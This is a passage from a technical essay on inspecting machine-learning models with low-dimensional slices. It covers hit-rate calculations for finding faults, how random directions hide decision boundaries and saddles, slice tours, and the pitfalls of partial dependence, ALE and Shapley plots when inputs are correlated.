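Fort and colleagues tested this on image classifiers whose inputs had 3,072 numbers each. They took random flat subspaces through a training image of one class and had an optimiser search each subspace for a point that the network would confidently assign to another class. For a well-trained network, subspaces with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50 percent confidence in any of the ten classes, so the class regions had effective dimensions above 3,000. Subspaces with too few dimensions missed even these very large regions. A person can't visually inspect 70 dimensions at once, although an optimiser can search them.

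### A fault that depends on four inputs out of twenty

Suppose a model has 20 independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a fault that occurs when four particular inputs each fall within their own band of width 0.1. The fault affects $0.1^4$ of all inputs, or 1 in 10,000. An inspector who doesn't know about the fault picks a random anchor and one of the 190 pairs of inputs at random, then looks at the slice through the anchor where only that pair varies.

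The two inputs on the axes vary over their whole range, so they always cross their bands, but the fixed inputs fall in their bands only by chance. The probability that the slice meets the failure region therefore depends on how many of the four inputs are on the axes.

| Relevant inputs on the axes | Number of pairs | Chance of a hit | What a hit looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 | 0.01 | A block covering 1% of the map |
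| One | 64 | 0.001 | A stripe covering 10% of the map |
| None | 120 | 0.0001 | The fault covers the whole map |

Averaging over the pairs gives

$$p = \frac{6 \times 0.01 + 64 \times 0.001 + 120 \times 0.0001}{190} = \frac{0.136}{190} \approx 0.00072,$$

or about 7 hits in 10,000 slices. The chance that $n$ independent slices all miss is $(1-p)^n$. To bring this down to 5 percent, the inspector needs

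$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx 4{,}200.$$

At ten seconds per slice, that is almost 12 hours of looking.

The alternative is to test single random inputs. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the fault, so the same calculation gives about 30,000 tests. Each test takes one evaluation of the model, whereas 4,200 slices drawn on a 20 by 20 grid take about 1.7 million evaluations, 56 times as many. A slice takes 400 times as much computing as a single test but has only seven times the chance of a hit, because its 400 points share at least 18 of their 20 coordinates. When a fixed input is outside its band, all 400 points miss.

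One-input slices need slightly fewer evaluations. About 10,700 slices are required, and at 20 points each they take 214,000 evaluations, still seven times as many as single tests.

Slices have an advantage that these counts leave out, because a person who sees an odd block in the corner of a map may recognise a problem that nobody had written a rule for. A computer can run 30,000 single tests quickly, but somebody has to tell it which outputs are unacceptable. However, the block covers only about 4 of the 400 grid points, and the person has to spot it among thousands of normal maps. If the fault covers the whole map, there is no edge to notice, and leaving out those hits raises the number of slices needed to about 4,600.

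Drawing all 190 maps through the same anchor, as HyperSlice does, makes the hits cluster. At least one map shows the fault whenever the anchor has two or more of the four inputs in their bands, which happens for 5.2 percent of anchors. One of the 190 maps shows it when exactly two inputs are in their bands, and 19 do when exactly three are. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, the inspector needs 56 anchors, or 10,640 maps, more than twice as many as with a new anchor for each map.

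Someone who suspects the right four inputs can inspect only the six pairs among them, which reduces the number of slices needed to 299. A fault that needs six inputs in their bands takes about 234,000 random slices to find. If a fault needs only two (an interaction order of two), one of the 190 maps shows it at every anchor.

### What a run of clean slices bounds

An inspector who has seen no failure in $n$ independently drawn slices can use the same formula to bound $q$, the share of all such slices in which this inspector would see one. The probability of seeing no failure in $n$ slices is $(1-q)^n$, which falls below 5 percent once $q$ exceeds roughly $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 slices with no visible failure, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of slices would show one.

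In the example with 20 inputs, the true share is 0.07 percent, well within that bound. An inspector who looks at 300 slices has an 81 percent chance of seeing none of the fault. That outcome is consistent with the rule, which only sets an upper limit on the share.

This result applies only to slices drawn in the same way. If the anchors come from last year's applicants, finding no failures puts no limit on failures among applicants of a kind the bank hasn't yet seen. The result also doesn't cover a deliberate search for bad inputs, which can concentrate on a region that random slices rarely reach. The draws must also be independent, so the 190 maps through one anchor count as a single draw. The result then concerns the share of anchors at which at least one map would show a failure.

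The bound also covers only failures that the inspector would notice. If they notice half of the failures in their slices, the bound on the share of slices containing a failure doubles to $6/n$. Usually nobody has measured how often inspectors notice failures.

The rule also bounds the share of individual inputs that fail, provided the inspector would notice every failure on a slice. Each anchor lies on its own slice, so the share of failing inputs can't exceed the share of slices that show a failure, which is at most about $3/n$. But $n$ clean single tests give the same bound with only one evaluation each. Neither kind of test limits how much harm a failure does or how many failures there will be in total. A bank that makes a million decisions a year with the 20-input model would still encounter the fault about 100 times.

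### Random directions make failures look far away

So far, the slices have varied named inputs. This makes little sense for images, where each input is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, so researchers often plot a network's behaviour along random directions that change every pixel a little. These plots can make an image look much farther from the nearest failure than it is.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the distance from an image to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. Let $r$ be the shortest distance in any direction. In a random slice with $m$ directions through the same image, they showed that the shortest distance is about

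$$r\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, as long as the boundary is nearly flat.

The reason is easiest to see when the boundary is flat. The shortest path to it, of length $r$, then runs along the perpendicular. An arrow of length 1 in that direction has a part of length $\ell$ that lies in the slice. Each step of length 1 within the slice brings us closer to the boundary by at most $\ell$, so the distance within the slice is $r/\ell$. The arrow's squared length is 1, and a random slice with $m$ of the $d$ directions captures on average a share $m/d$ of it, so $\ell$ is about $\sqrt{m/d}$.

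A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with $m = 2$ the factor is about 270. A plot can therefore show the same label out to a distance of 100 in every direction in the plane, even if there is a different label at a distance of 0.4 off it.

With so few directions, the factor varies widely between slices. For a flat boundary, 95 percent of random planes give a factor between about 140 and 1,700, and the median is near 330. Fawzi and colleagues' bounds become tight only for slices of about 250 directions or more.

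The theorem's flatness condition is also very strict for small slices. The boundary may bend, but the radius of its tightest bend must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance $r$, multiplied by a further constant that is large when $m$ is small. For a two-direction slice of the image above, the radius must be at least 376,000 times the distance, even before multiplying by that constant.

The formula's predictions were close to the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured in four networks. They used 1,000 images for each network and slices with between a hundredth and all of the input dimensions. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. For the two networks with large images, however, even the smallest slices had about 1,500 dimensions, so these averages are little evidence of how accurate the formula is for the planes that people look at.

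To check that the boundaries were flat enough, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices of them. The lines looked almost straight except where the regions of several classes met. This is weak support for the flatness condition, which concerns the tightest bend anywhere on the boundary. They acknowledge that the plotted curves don't measure that bend, and they used plots because it is hard to estimate with so many inputs.

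One direction in their plots was chosen to lead straight to the nearest boundary point. A slice containing this direction shows the true distance to the boundary, but finding the direction requires an optimiser, which already detects the nearest failure without the plot.

### Random directions average the curvature

Something similar happens with the shape of a function. Researchers who study training often plot the loss, a measure of a network's error on its training data, as a function of the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The anchor is the trained network. If the loss rises in every direction from the anchor, training has reached a minimum. If it rises in some directions and falls in others, the anchor is a saddle, and the loss could still go down.

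Near a point where the slope is zero, we can choose perpendicular axes along which the function curves separately, with curvatures $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$. Positive values mean that it curves up and negative values that it curves down. For a random direction $u$ of length 1,

$$f(a + tu) \approx f(a) + \frac{t^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa_i u_i^2.$$

On average each $u_i^2$ equals $1/N$, so the expected curvature along a random direction is the plain mean of all the curvatures.

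If a function has 990 curvatures of $+1$ and 10 of $-10$ at a point, their mean is $(990 - 100)/1000 = 0.89$. In ten directions the function curves down ten times as sharply as it curves up in the others, but a random line through the point shows a curvature of 0.89, give or take about 0.05. The chance that such a line curves down at all is less than one in ten trillion, so a random slice through this point will almost certainly show what looks like a minimum.

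Downward directions can be far more common than this and still stay hidden. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, began with a saddle that had equal numbers of curvatures of $+1$ and $-1$. They estimated that about a quarter of random two-direction slices failed to show it as a saddle. Next they took one with 1,000 upward and 800 downward directions and drew 10,000 random slices. Only about 0.5 percent showed a saddle. (The paper also lists 900 downward directions, but its formula for the function gives 800. With 900, nearly a fifth of the slices would have shown the saddle.)

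Böttcher and Wheeler found the same thing in two trained image classifiers. In ResNet-56, which has 855,770 weights, the curvatures ranged from $-16.4$ to $5{,}007.9$, and in DenseNet-121, with almost 7 million weights, from $-109.1$ to $1{,}937.5$. Both networks were at saddles but looked like minima in random slices. The saddles became visible when Böttcher and Wheeler plotted the loss along the directions with the largest upward and the largest downward curvature, which can be computed from the Hessian matrix of second derivatives. For DenseNet-121, moving a short distance along the downward direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the anchor, but the loss on test images there was large, so moving there would not have made a better classifier.

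*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) made random slices of the loss popular, but it also warned that they can hide downward curvature. If a random slice curves downward somewhere, the full function does too, but a slice that curves up everywhere only shows that the mean curvature is positive. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore computed the largest and smallest curvatures at every point of their plots. Where a plot looked like a smooth bowl, the downward curvatures were tiny. For one network, they were less than 1 percent of the upward ones over a large area. They concluded that the plots had missed nothing major.

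The two papers disagree less than it seems, because whether random slices of the loss mislead seems to depend on the network. In Böttcher and Wheeler's ResNet-56, the strongest downward curvature is only 0.3 percent of the strongest upward curvature, and following it gained little. In their DenseNet-121, the figure is nearly 6 percent, and the gain was large. In both papers, finding out whether the slices misled took a separate calculation, not just the slices.

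Random slices are good at estimating averages. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to one-direction slices and averaged their curvatures to estimate the total curvature correctly without computing second derivatives. However, an inspector looking for failures usually cares about the extremes.

### Searching for informative slices

All of these odds assume that the inspector draws slices at random, but the inspector can also choose them deliberately. The Hessian directions, for example, show the strongest curvatures at the anchor but contain no information about a fault some distance away, while other methods search more widely.

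Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, built on the grand tour, an animation that turns smoothly from one random projection of a dataset to the next. Their slice tour highlights the points that lie within a distance $h$ of the current plane and fades the rest. The plane usually passes through the centre of the data, and its two axes can be mixtures of any number of inputs. To use the tour on a model, an analyst samples many inputs, runs the model on each, and colours the points by its predictions. (Some other tours follow the data instead of turning at random.)

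The tour showed structure that projections had hidden. One test used a simulated dataset about pollen grains with five variables, in which points near the centre spell "EUREKA". A very thin slice showed that something was there, and zooming in made the word readable. In a model that classified wines from three measurements, the slices showed that the region for one class was a ball. In another wine model, with five measurements, they showed that a boundary that looked almost straight in projection was curved near the centre.

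A viewer still has to wait for a good plane to come along. Laa, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Hole or Grain?*, automated the waiting with a method named section pursuit, which gives each plane a score and searches for the highest. It divides the plane into bins. Let $s_k$ be the share of the points inside the slice that fall in bin $k$, and $c_k$ the share of the points outside the slice that fall in the same bin when projected onto the plane. The score for holes is

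$$I = \sum_k \left[c_k - s_k\right]_{>\varepsilon},$$

where the brackets mean that only differences larger than $\varepsilon$ count, so that the score doesn't add up noise. It is high when the slice is empty in places where the projection looks full. Swapping $s_k$ and $c_k$ gives a score for dense clumps. Before comparing the shares, the method reweights the bins, because even data without any structure pile up towards the centre in a projection.

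To examine the region that a classifier assigns to one class, Laa and colleagues delete all the sampled points in it. This leaves a hole, and they then search for the plane that cuts through it best. They tried this on a model that used four fatty acids to predict where in Italy an olive oil came from. The search started from a slice over two of the acids in which the model never predicted West Liguria. It ended at a slice that mixed several acids, in which the model predicted West Liguria over a large area.

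The boundary in this final slice was straight, but it was clearly curved in a lower-scoring slice over two other acids. The search succeeded by its own score, since it found a large hole, but an inspector might have learned more from the curved boundary.

They also applied it to a seven-parameter theory in particle physics, where some parameter combinations give impossible particle masses. The search found slices showing a complicated boundary between possible and impossible combinations, which projections had hidden. The best slice mixed all seven parameters, which they admit makes it hard to interpret. An inspector who finds a strange shape in such a slice may not know which input to worry about.

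The search needs a great many points. For points spread evenly in a ball, with $h$ a tenth of the ball's radius, a central slice contains about 15 percent of them in three dimensions, 2 percent in four and 0.25 percent in five. In 20 dimensions the share is about one in $10^{17}$, so a slice of that thickness would be empty with any practical number of points. A thicker slice holds more points but blurs small features. The applications in both papers used at most seven dimensions, including a physics dataset that the researchers first reduced from 56 dimensions to six.

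The method also assumes that the points fill a ball and that the interesting structure is near its centre. Inputs with fixed ranges fill a box instead, so Laa and colleagues cut off the corners, which they expect to matter little in low dimensions. With 20 inputs, the largest ball that fits in the box takes up about one part in 40 million of its volume, so cutting off the corners would remove nearly all of the box, including almost all of the fault in the earlier example.

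A search also needs a score that improves as the plane gets closer to the best one. Laa and colleagues use the term squint angle for how far a plane can turn away from the best view before the structure disappears. If the angle is wide, the score rises gradually and the search can move towards the best plane. If the failure region is small, the score may be flat almost everywhere, and the search is then no better than drawing planes at random until one happens to be close to the best.

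Finally, someone has to mark the points to delete. For a known class this is easy, because the model supplies the label. To search for a failure region, the analyst needs a rule for recognising failures and a sample that already contains some. About 100 of a million random inputs to the 20-input model would trigger the fault, and a computer could use such a rule to list them. The sampling would therefore find the fault before anyone looked at a slice, though a good slice might then help someone understand it.

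## Simulations with known answers: correlated inputs and regions without data

The hit rates in the previous section assume that inputs vary independently, but in most real datasets they are correlated. For example, taller people tend to weigh more, and people with high incomes tend to have larger mortgages. A slice doesn't account for these correlations, so it can soon reach combinations of inputs that never occur.

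If two inputs each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9, then among cases with $x_2 = -2$, the values of $x_1$ centre on $0.9 \times (-2) = -1.8$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$. If an ICE curve for one of these cases runs from $x_1 = -2$ to $x_1 = 2$, only about its first quarter lies within two standard deviations of that centre, and its right-hand end is almost nine standard deviations away.

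Averaging many such curves doesn't solve the problem. At $x_1 = 2$, the partial dependence curve averages predictions over the $x_2$ values of all cases, but the cases with $x_1 = 2$ have an $x_2$ near 1.8. About 83 percent of the points in the average are more than two standard deviations from that value.

*Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* gives a physical example. A very high reading at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres can only come from an atmosphere dominated by carbon dioxide, which would also make the readings at 4.2 and 4.4 micrometres high. A one-input slice raises only the 4.3 reading, producing a spectrum no atmosphere could have.

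A model may predict badly for meaningful combinations of inputs that its training data didn't contain. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers this a more important problem than impossible inputs. To measure the errors, researchers need to know the right answers, so they simulate data from a formula they chose.

### Flexible models outside their training data

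Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, used a linear formula with ten inputs:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and each input was spread evenly between 0 and 1. All inputs were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which were linked through a Gaussian copula, a way of correlating inputs without changing how each is distributed. The correlation parameter was set to either 0 or 0.9. Each of 50 repetitions involved simulating 2,000 observations and training a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, and a linear model.

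The correct partial dependence and ICE curves for $x_1$ are all straight lines with slope 1. Hooker and Mentch proved that, for the linear models, both kinds of curve are straight lines whose slope is the fitted coefficient, whatever the correlation. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, the neural networks' partial dependence curves varied more from one repetition to the next, and their ICE curves strayed far from the true line. Each plotted ICE curve was an average over 50 repetitions, so the curves from a single network would have been more erratic.

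The forests' partial dependence curves changed less. Forests tend to flatten a curve near the ends of an input's range, and the correlation seemed to reduce this flattening. A viewer comparing the plots for $x_1$ and $x_3$ could therefore think that $x_1$ matters more, although both have a coefficient of 1.

The same distortion was clearer in importance scores, which measure how much shuffling one input reduces a model's accuracy. In both the forests and the networks, $x_1$ and $x_2$ scored higher than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, and often higher than $x_9$, whose coefficient is 1.2. The linear models' scores ranked these inputs correctly. In a variant of the simulation with up to 5,000 observations, more data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

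A smaller simulation, with two inputs and a correlation parameter of 0.9, shows where the forests go wrong. Only the first input affects the outcome, so $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. The data lie along the diagonal where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are similar, so the corner around $(0.9, 0.1)$ is nearly empty, and any box that covers it must extend far enough to include some data. A box that extends sideways includes cases where both inputs are near 0.1, so the tree predicts about 0.1 for the corner, while a box that extends upwards includes cases where both are near 0.9, so the tree predicts about 0.9.

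Suppose half the trees do one and half do the other. The forest then predicts 0.5 at a point where the right answer is 0.9. A slice over $x_2$ through this point climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 as $x_2$ rises, although $x_2$ has no effect on the right answer.

Hooker and Mentch found that the ICE curves in this simulation were reasonably close to the truth where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere. The forests' main error was the bias just described. The neural networks' main problem was variance, with networks trained on different samples disagreeing strongly in the empty corners. A clean slice through an empty region is therefore weak evidence about how a network will behave there after retraining, even on the same kind of data.

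Hooker and Mentch conclude that distortion requires both a flexible learner and correlated inputs. Their linear models had an advantage because the true function was also linear. Grömping points out that when inputs are strongly correlated, even linear models that disagree in the empty regions can fit the data about equally well. This was hardly a problem in Hooker and Mentch's simulations because they had 2,000 observations and so little noise.

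*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce (2026)* argues that a tree ensemble's predictions outside the support stay within the range of values it learned from data, which keeps its partial dependence curves close to the right scale even at a correlation of 0.85. It didn't test this by comparing estimates on and off the support. It also offers a check, in which an inspector adds up a model's one-input curves and sees whether stretching or shrinking each curve improves the resulting predictions. With independent inputs, rescaling can't help. In the paper's simulations, the improvement was 1 to 2 percent at a correlation of 0.3 and 4 to 59 percent at 0.85.

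### Accumulated local effects

A model can be very accurate and still produce misleading plots. Apley simulated 200 points close to the line $x_2 = x_1$, with an outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise, and trained a small neural network on them. In cross-validation the network explained between 96.5 and 97.5 percent of the variance, close to the theoretical limit of about 97.2. Yet across 50 simulated datasets, many of its partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be of much use. The curves included predictions from regions without data, where cross-validation could not measure the network's accuracy.

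A marginal plot avoids this problem by averaging only over real cases near each value of $x_1$, but its curve mixes the effects of both inputs because cases with a high $x_1$ also have a high $x_2$. When Apley tried this on a tree model, the marginal curves for the two inputs were almost the same, although one input's true effect is a straight line and the other's is a parabola.

The ALE curve averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves:

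$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(t) = \int_{z_0}^{t} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz \; - \; c.$$

Here $z_0$ lies just below the smallest observed value of the input, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero over the data. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Divide the range of input $j$ into $K$ intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case, compute the prediction with input $j$ at the upper edge of its interval and again at the lower edge, leave the other inputs alone, and take the difference.
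3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Subtract the constant.

This procedure never moves a case beyond the edges of its own interval, so with narrow intervals the model only has to predict for inputs much like real ones. The subtraction in step 2 also cancels the other input's effect. In Apley's example, the true difference is $(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$. In all 50 datasets, the network's ALE curves were close to the true effects. ALE curves also need less computing, because each case takes two evaluations instead of one for every point on the axis, which is 25 times fewer with 50 points.

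However, an ALE curve can't show a failure that lies well outside the data. Suppose nobody over 55 in the bank's records owes more than 30. If the interval around age 62 doesn't reach down to 55, the toy loan model's ALE curve over age is flat, and the 20-point penalty stays hidden until an older applicant with a large debt applies. A slice over age at a debt of 40 shows the penalty.

The curve's shape can also surprise people. Grömping worked out the curves for a linear model with a single interaction,

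$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ averages 10 and $x_2$ averages 50. Every slice over $x_2$ is a straight line. The partial dependence curve is $210 + 0.5x_2$ whatever the correlation between the inputs, but the ALE curve depends on it:

| Correlation | ALE curve for $x_2$, up to a constant | Slope at $x_2 = 40$ | Slope at $x_2 = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | $2.3x_2 - 0.018x_2^2$ | 0.86 | 0.14 |
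| 0 | $0.5x_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | $-1.3x_2 + 0.018x_2^2$ | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The slope of a slice over $x_2$ is $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$. With a positive correlation, cases with a large $x_2$ tend to have a large $x_1$, so their slopes are greater and the ALE curve bends upwards. The curve correctly shows the average slope among the cases at each value of $x_2$, but a viewer who takes the bend for a property of the model will be wrong, since the model is the same in all three rows.

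Apley had anticipated this objection with the function $x_1x_2$ and two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$. The ALE curve for $x_1$ is then $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$, while the partial dependence curve is zero because opposing effects cancel. Apley finds it unclear whether either curve is more meaningful and calls the debate "largely academic", because nobody should read one-input curves in isolation when there is a strong interaction. Grömping would reply that people usually look at one-input curves before they know about any interactions, so these curves need to make sense on their own.

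Choosing $K$, the number of intervals, is a more practical difficulty. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) estimated ALE curves from 60 simulated cases. Five equally wide intervals were too coarse to follow the true curve, and fifty left an average of just over one case in each, which made the estimate very noisy. The paper's version of ALE chooses the widths automatically, and it used several narrow intervals where the effect was changing and a single wide one where it was constant.

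### Splitting the error into parts

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separated the sources of error in both kinds of curve. They compared the curve computed from a fitted model with the same kind of curve computed from the true function, and showed that the mean squared error is

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}.$$

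Model bias is the learner's systematic error. Estimation bias comes from computing the curve with limited data, for instance when an ALE interval contains no cases. Model variance is how much the curve changes when the learner trains on a fresh sample, and estimation variance is how much one model's curve changes with the cases used to draw it. For partial dependence, estimation variance is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. For ALE it's roughly proportional to $K/n$, where $K$ is the number of intervals, because each average uses only the cases in one interval. If the input doesn't interact with any other, centred partial dependence and ALE curves both have zero estimation variance.

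Heiß and colleagues then ran simulations in three settings, with 1,250 or 10,000 cases and 30 repetitions of each combination. The learners were XGBoost and an additive model with pair terms, each in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. In the only setting with correlated inputs, the true function was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, and the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was 0.9. The errors below are for the curves over $x_1$ when they trained the tuned models on four fifths of the cases and drew the curves from the rest.

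| Model | Cases | Error of partial dependence curve | Error of ALE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive with pairs | 1,250 | 0.0089 | 0.0148 |
| XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.3008 | 0.0471 |
| XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.1802 | 0.0054 |

The true partial dependence curve is a straight line from about −2 to 2. With 1,250 cases, XGBoost's estimate was typically off by about 0.55, and bias accounted for 96 percent of the squared error. Using eight times as many cases reduced the error by only 40 percent, compared with 89 percent for the ALE curve. This is probably because new cases fall along the same diagonal as the old ones and leave the corners nearly empty. The additive model's error was small at the same correlation because its form matches the true function, so it extrapolates well into the corners. This supports Hooker and Mentch's claim that correlation alone isn't enough to cause large errors.

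The two error columns measure error against different targets, since the true ALE curve for $x_1$ is the parabola $x_1 + 0.45(x_1^2 - 1)$ instead of a line. XGBoost's ALE curve was much closer to its own target, but we can't infer from this which target an inspector should care about.

In a setting with seven independent inputs, where the ALE and partial dependence curves have the same target, the ALE curve did worse. For an input that interacts with another, the ALE curve of tuned XGBoost had a variance of 0.094 with 250 held-out cases, about 0.074 of which came from the sampling of those cases. The figures for the partial dependence curve were 0.028 and 0.004. With around 100 intervals, each ALE average used only two or three cases.

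For this reason, Heiß and colleagues consider it safe, and often better, to draw the curves from the training data. They found that the bias this could in theory add was negligible, and that the larger sample helped. For XGBoost with 1,250 cases and correlated inputs, using the training data lowered the ALE error from 0.0471 to 0.0162, but the partial dependence error only from 0.3008 to 0.2807. For overfitted models, they recommend averaging curves from several cross-validation fits. All of these results come from two kinds of model and a handful of inputs, so it's unclear how large the errors would be with dozens of correlated inputs.

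### Anchors with data around them

Another response is to keep drawing slices but choose anchors with data nearby and show viewers where those data are. Hurley and colleagues built condvis2 to do this. In their test with 15 inputs, far more cases lay near the slices in real data than in simulated data with independent inputs.

"Near" means within one standard deviation on every fixed input. If the inputs are independent and normal, two random cases are that close on a given input 52 percent of the time, but on all 14 fixed inputs in only about one of every 9,000 pairs. With 2,000 such cases, a typical slice passes near only its anchor. Real data are more clustered, partly because cases that agree on one input tend to agree on correlated ones. Correlation gives an anchor more neighbours, but it shortens the part of the slice that stays among them.

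Even in the real datasets, most of these neighbours weren't very close. The program gives each case a similarity score

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d$ is its distance from the slice and $\sigma$ is a threshold that the user can change. Cases on the slice appear in full colour, more distant ones fade towards the white background, and those beyond the threshold disappear. For the dataset on Ames houses, the 16 cases near an average slice had a total similarity of 4.3. The anchor contributes 1 to this, so the other 15 average only 0.22. In the decathlon data the corresponding average is 0.11. The neighbours are also scattered along the whole length of the slice, so any one stretch may have few or none.

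Viewers can tell from the fading when they have moved outside the region with data. Hurley and colleagues fitted a random forest to records of daily bike rentals and plotted its predictions against temperature. When they set humidity to 90 percent and wind speed to 10 km per hour, the curve still looked complete, but the plot showed only one record, and it was barely visible.

The program offers tours that visit a series of anchors, so users don't have to hunt for good ones. One kind groups the data into clusters and stops at their centres. In both real datasets, 30 such stops came near more than a quarter of all cases. A lack-of-fit tour goes to the cases whose predictions were furthest from the actual outcome, and another tour goes to those on which two models disagree most. On the bike data, a five-stop lack-of-fit tour found cases that both a random forest and an additive model had predicted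 badly, and all five were from 2012. The computer finds the failures, much as in section pursuit, and the slices help a person see what these cases have in common. But a lack-of-fit tour requires the actual outcomes, so it can only stop at failures that have already happened.

Hurley and colleagues consider the method useful for up to about 30 inputs. With more, they recommend choosing the important ones and fixing the rest at their initial values for the whole session. If the choice is poor, the curve may not represent the predictions for the cases drawn around it.

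A static plot can also show which input combinations are plausible. Hooker and Mentch drew each ICE curve as a solid line where $x_1$ was plausible given the other inputs, and as a broken line elsewhere. They could work out the plausible range exactly because they had generated the data, but an analyst with real data would have to estimate it. They also warn against averaging only the solid parts, since that could attribute changes caused by $x_2$ to $x_1$, as a marginal plot does.

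### True to the model or true to the data

Current guides mostly advise against partial dependence plots when inputs are correlated. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare (2026)* gives this advice to clinical researchers, the textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* warns readers not to trust the plots in that situation, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends ALE instead. The advice is sound for someone who wants to know how a model treats the cases it receives now, but less clearly right for someone looking for failures.

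Another example from Gkolemis and colleagues shows the difference. Their function has an input $x_3$ that nearly equals $x_1$, and five sixths of the cases have negative values of both. It contains the term

$$\sin(2\pi x_1)\left(\mathbb{1}[x_1 < 0] - 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_3 < 0]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For nearly all real cases with a positive $x_1$, $x_3$ is positive too and the term vanishes. The partial dependence curve nevertheless dips by up to 1.67 there, because it combines positive values of $x_1$ with other cases' negative values of $x_3$. Gkolemis and colleagues call the plot completely misleading. But they wrote the function down instead of training a model, so no learner extrapolated badly, and the function really does return those low values for those inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ were readings from two sensors and one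 of them broke, the dip would appear in practice.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the choice for Shapley values, the attribution scores behind SHAP, which depend on how the method fills in inputs that it treats as unknown. The interventional version ignores the known inputs when filling in the rest, as a partial dependence plot does, and in the paper's terms is true to the model. The observational version uses values that usually accompany the known inputs, as a marginal plot does, and is true to the data.

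Researchers have defended both versions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the observational version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management, objected that the interventional version evaluates the model at points where there are no data and can give correlated inputs implausibly large scores. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects (2025)* notes that the two kinds of importance measure often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated, and that each has serious shortcomings.

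Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and they give an example for each side. In the first, they trained a model on peer-to-peer loans and let hypothetical applicants replace up to ten of their inputs with the average value, starting with the inputs that had the highest scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the interventional scores set the order. This result was nearly guaranteed because their model was linear, and in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change from replacing an input with its average.

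The second example simulated patients' responses to a drug from real measurements of 1,000 genes, 40 of which affected the response. The observational scores recovered more of the 40 than the interventional scores did. The model tended to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others, so the interventional scores, which follow the model, left them out too. With a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, the interventional scores were also spread over them, so the choice of model can remove part of the disagreement between the two kinds of score.

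Either kind of plot can mislead an inspector looking for failures. Plots that are true to the data can show an effect for an input that the model never uses, as Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) point out for marginal plots in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. Chen and colleagues saw the equivalent in their observational scores when they trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without giving it body mass index. The scores still attributed part of the predictions to body mass index because it was correlated with inputs that the model did use. This would be a false alarm for someone debugging the model, but it could be what a regulator needs to find out whether a lender's model depends on age through other inputs, which a slice can't show.

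A plot that shows the model accurately can still mislead an inspector. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with two measurements, one containing a signal plus noise and the other only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first. Its partial dependence curve over the second measurement therefore slopes downwards, although that measurement is unrelated to the outcome. An inspector might well think the slope is a mistake and remove the input, which would make the model worse.

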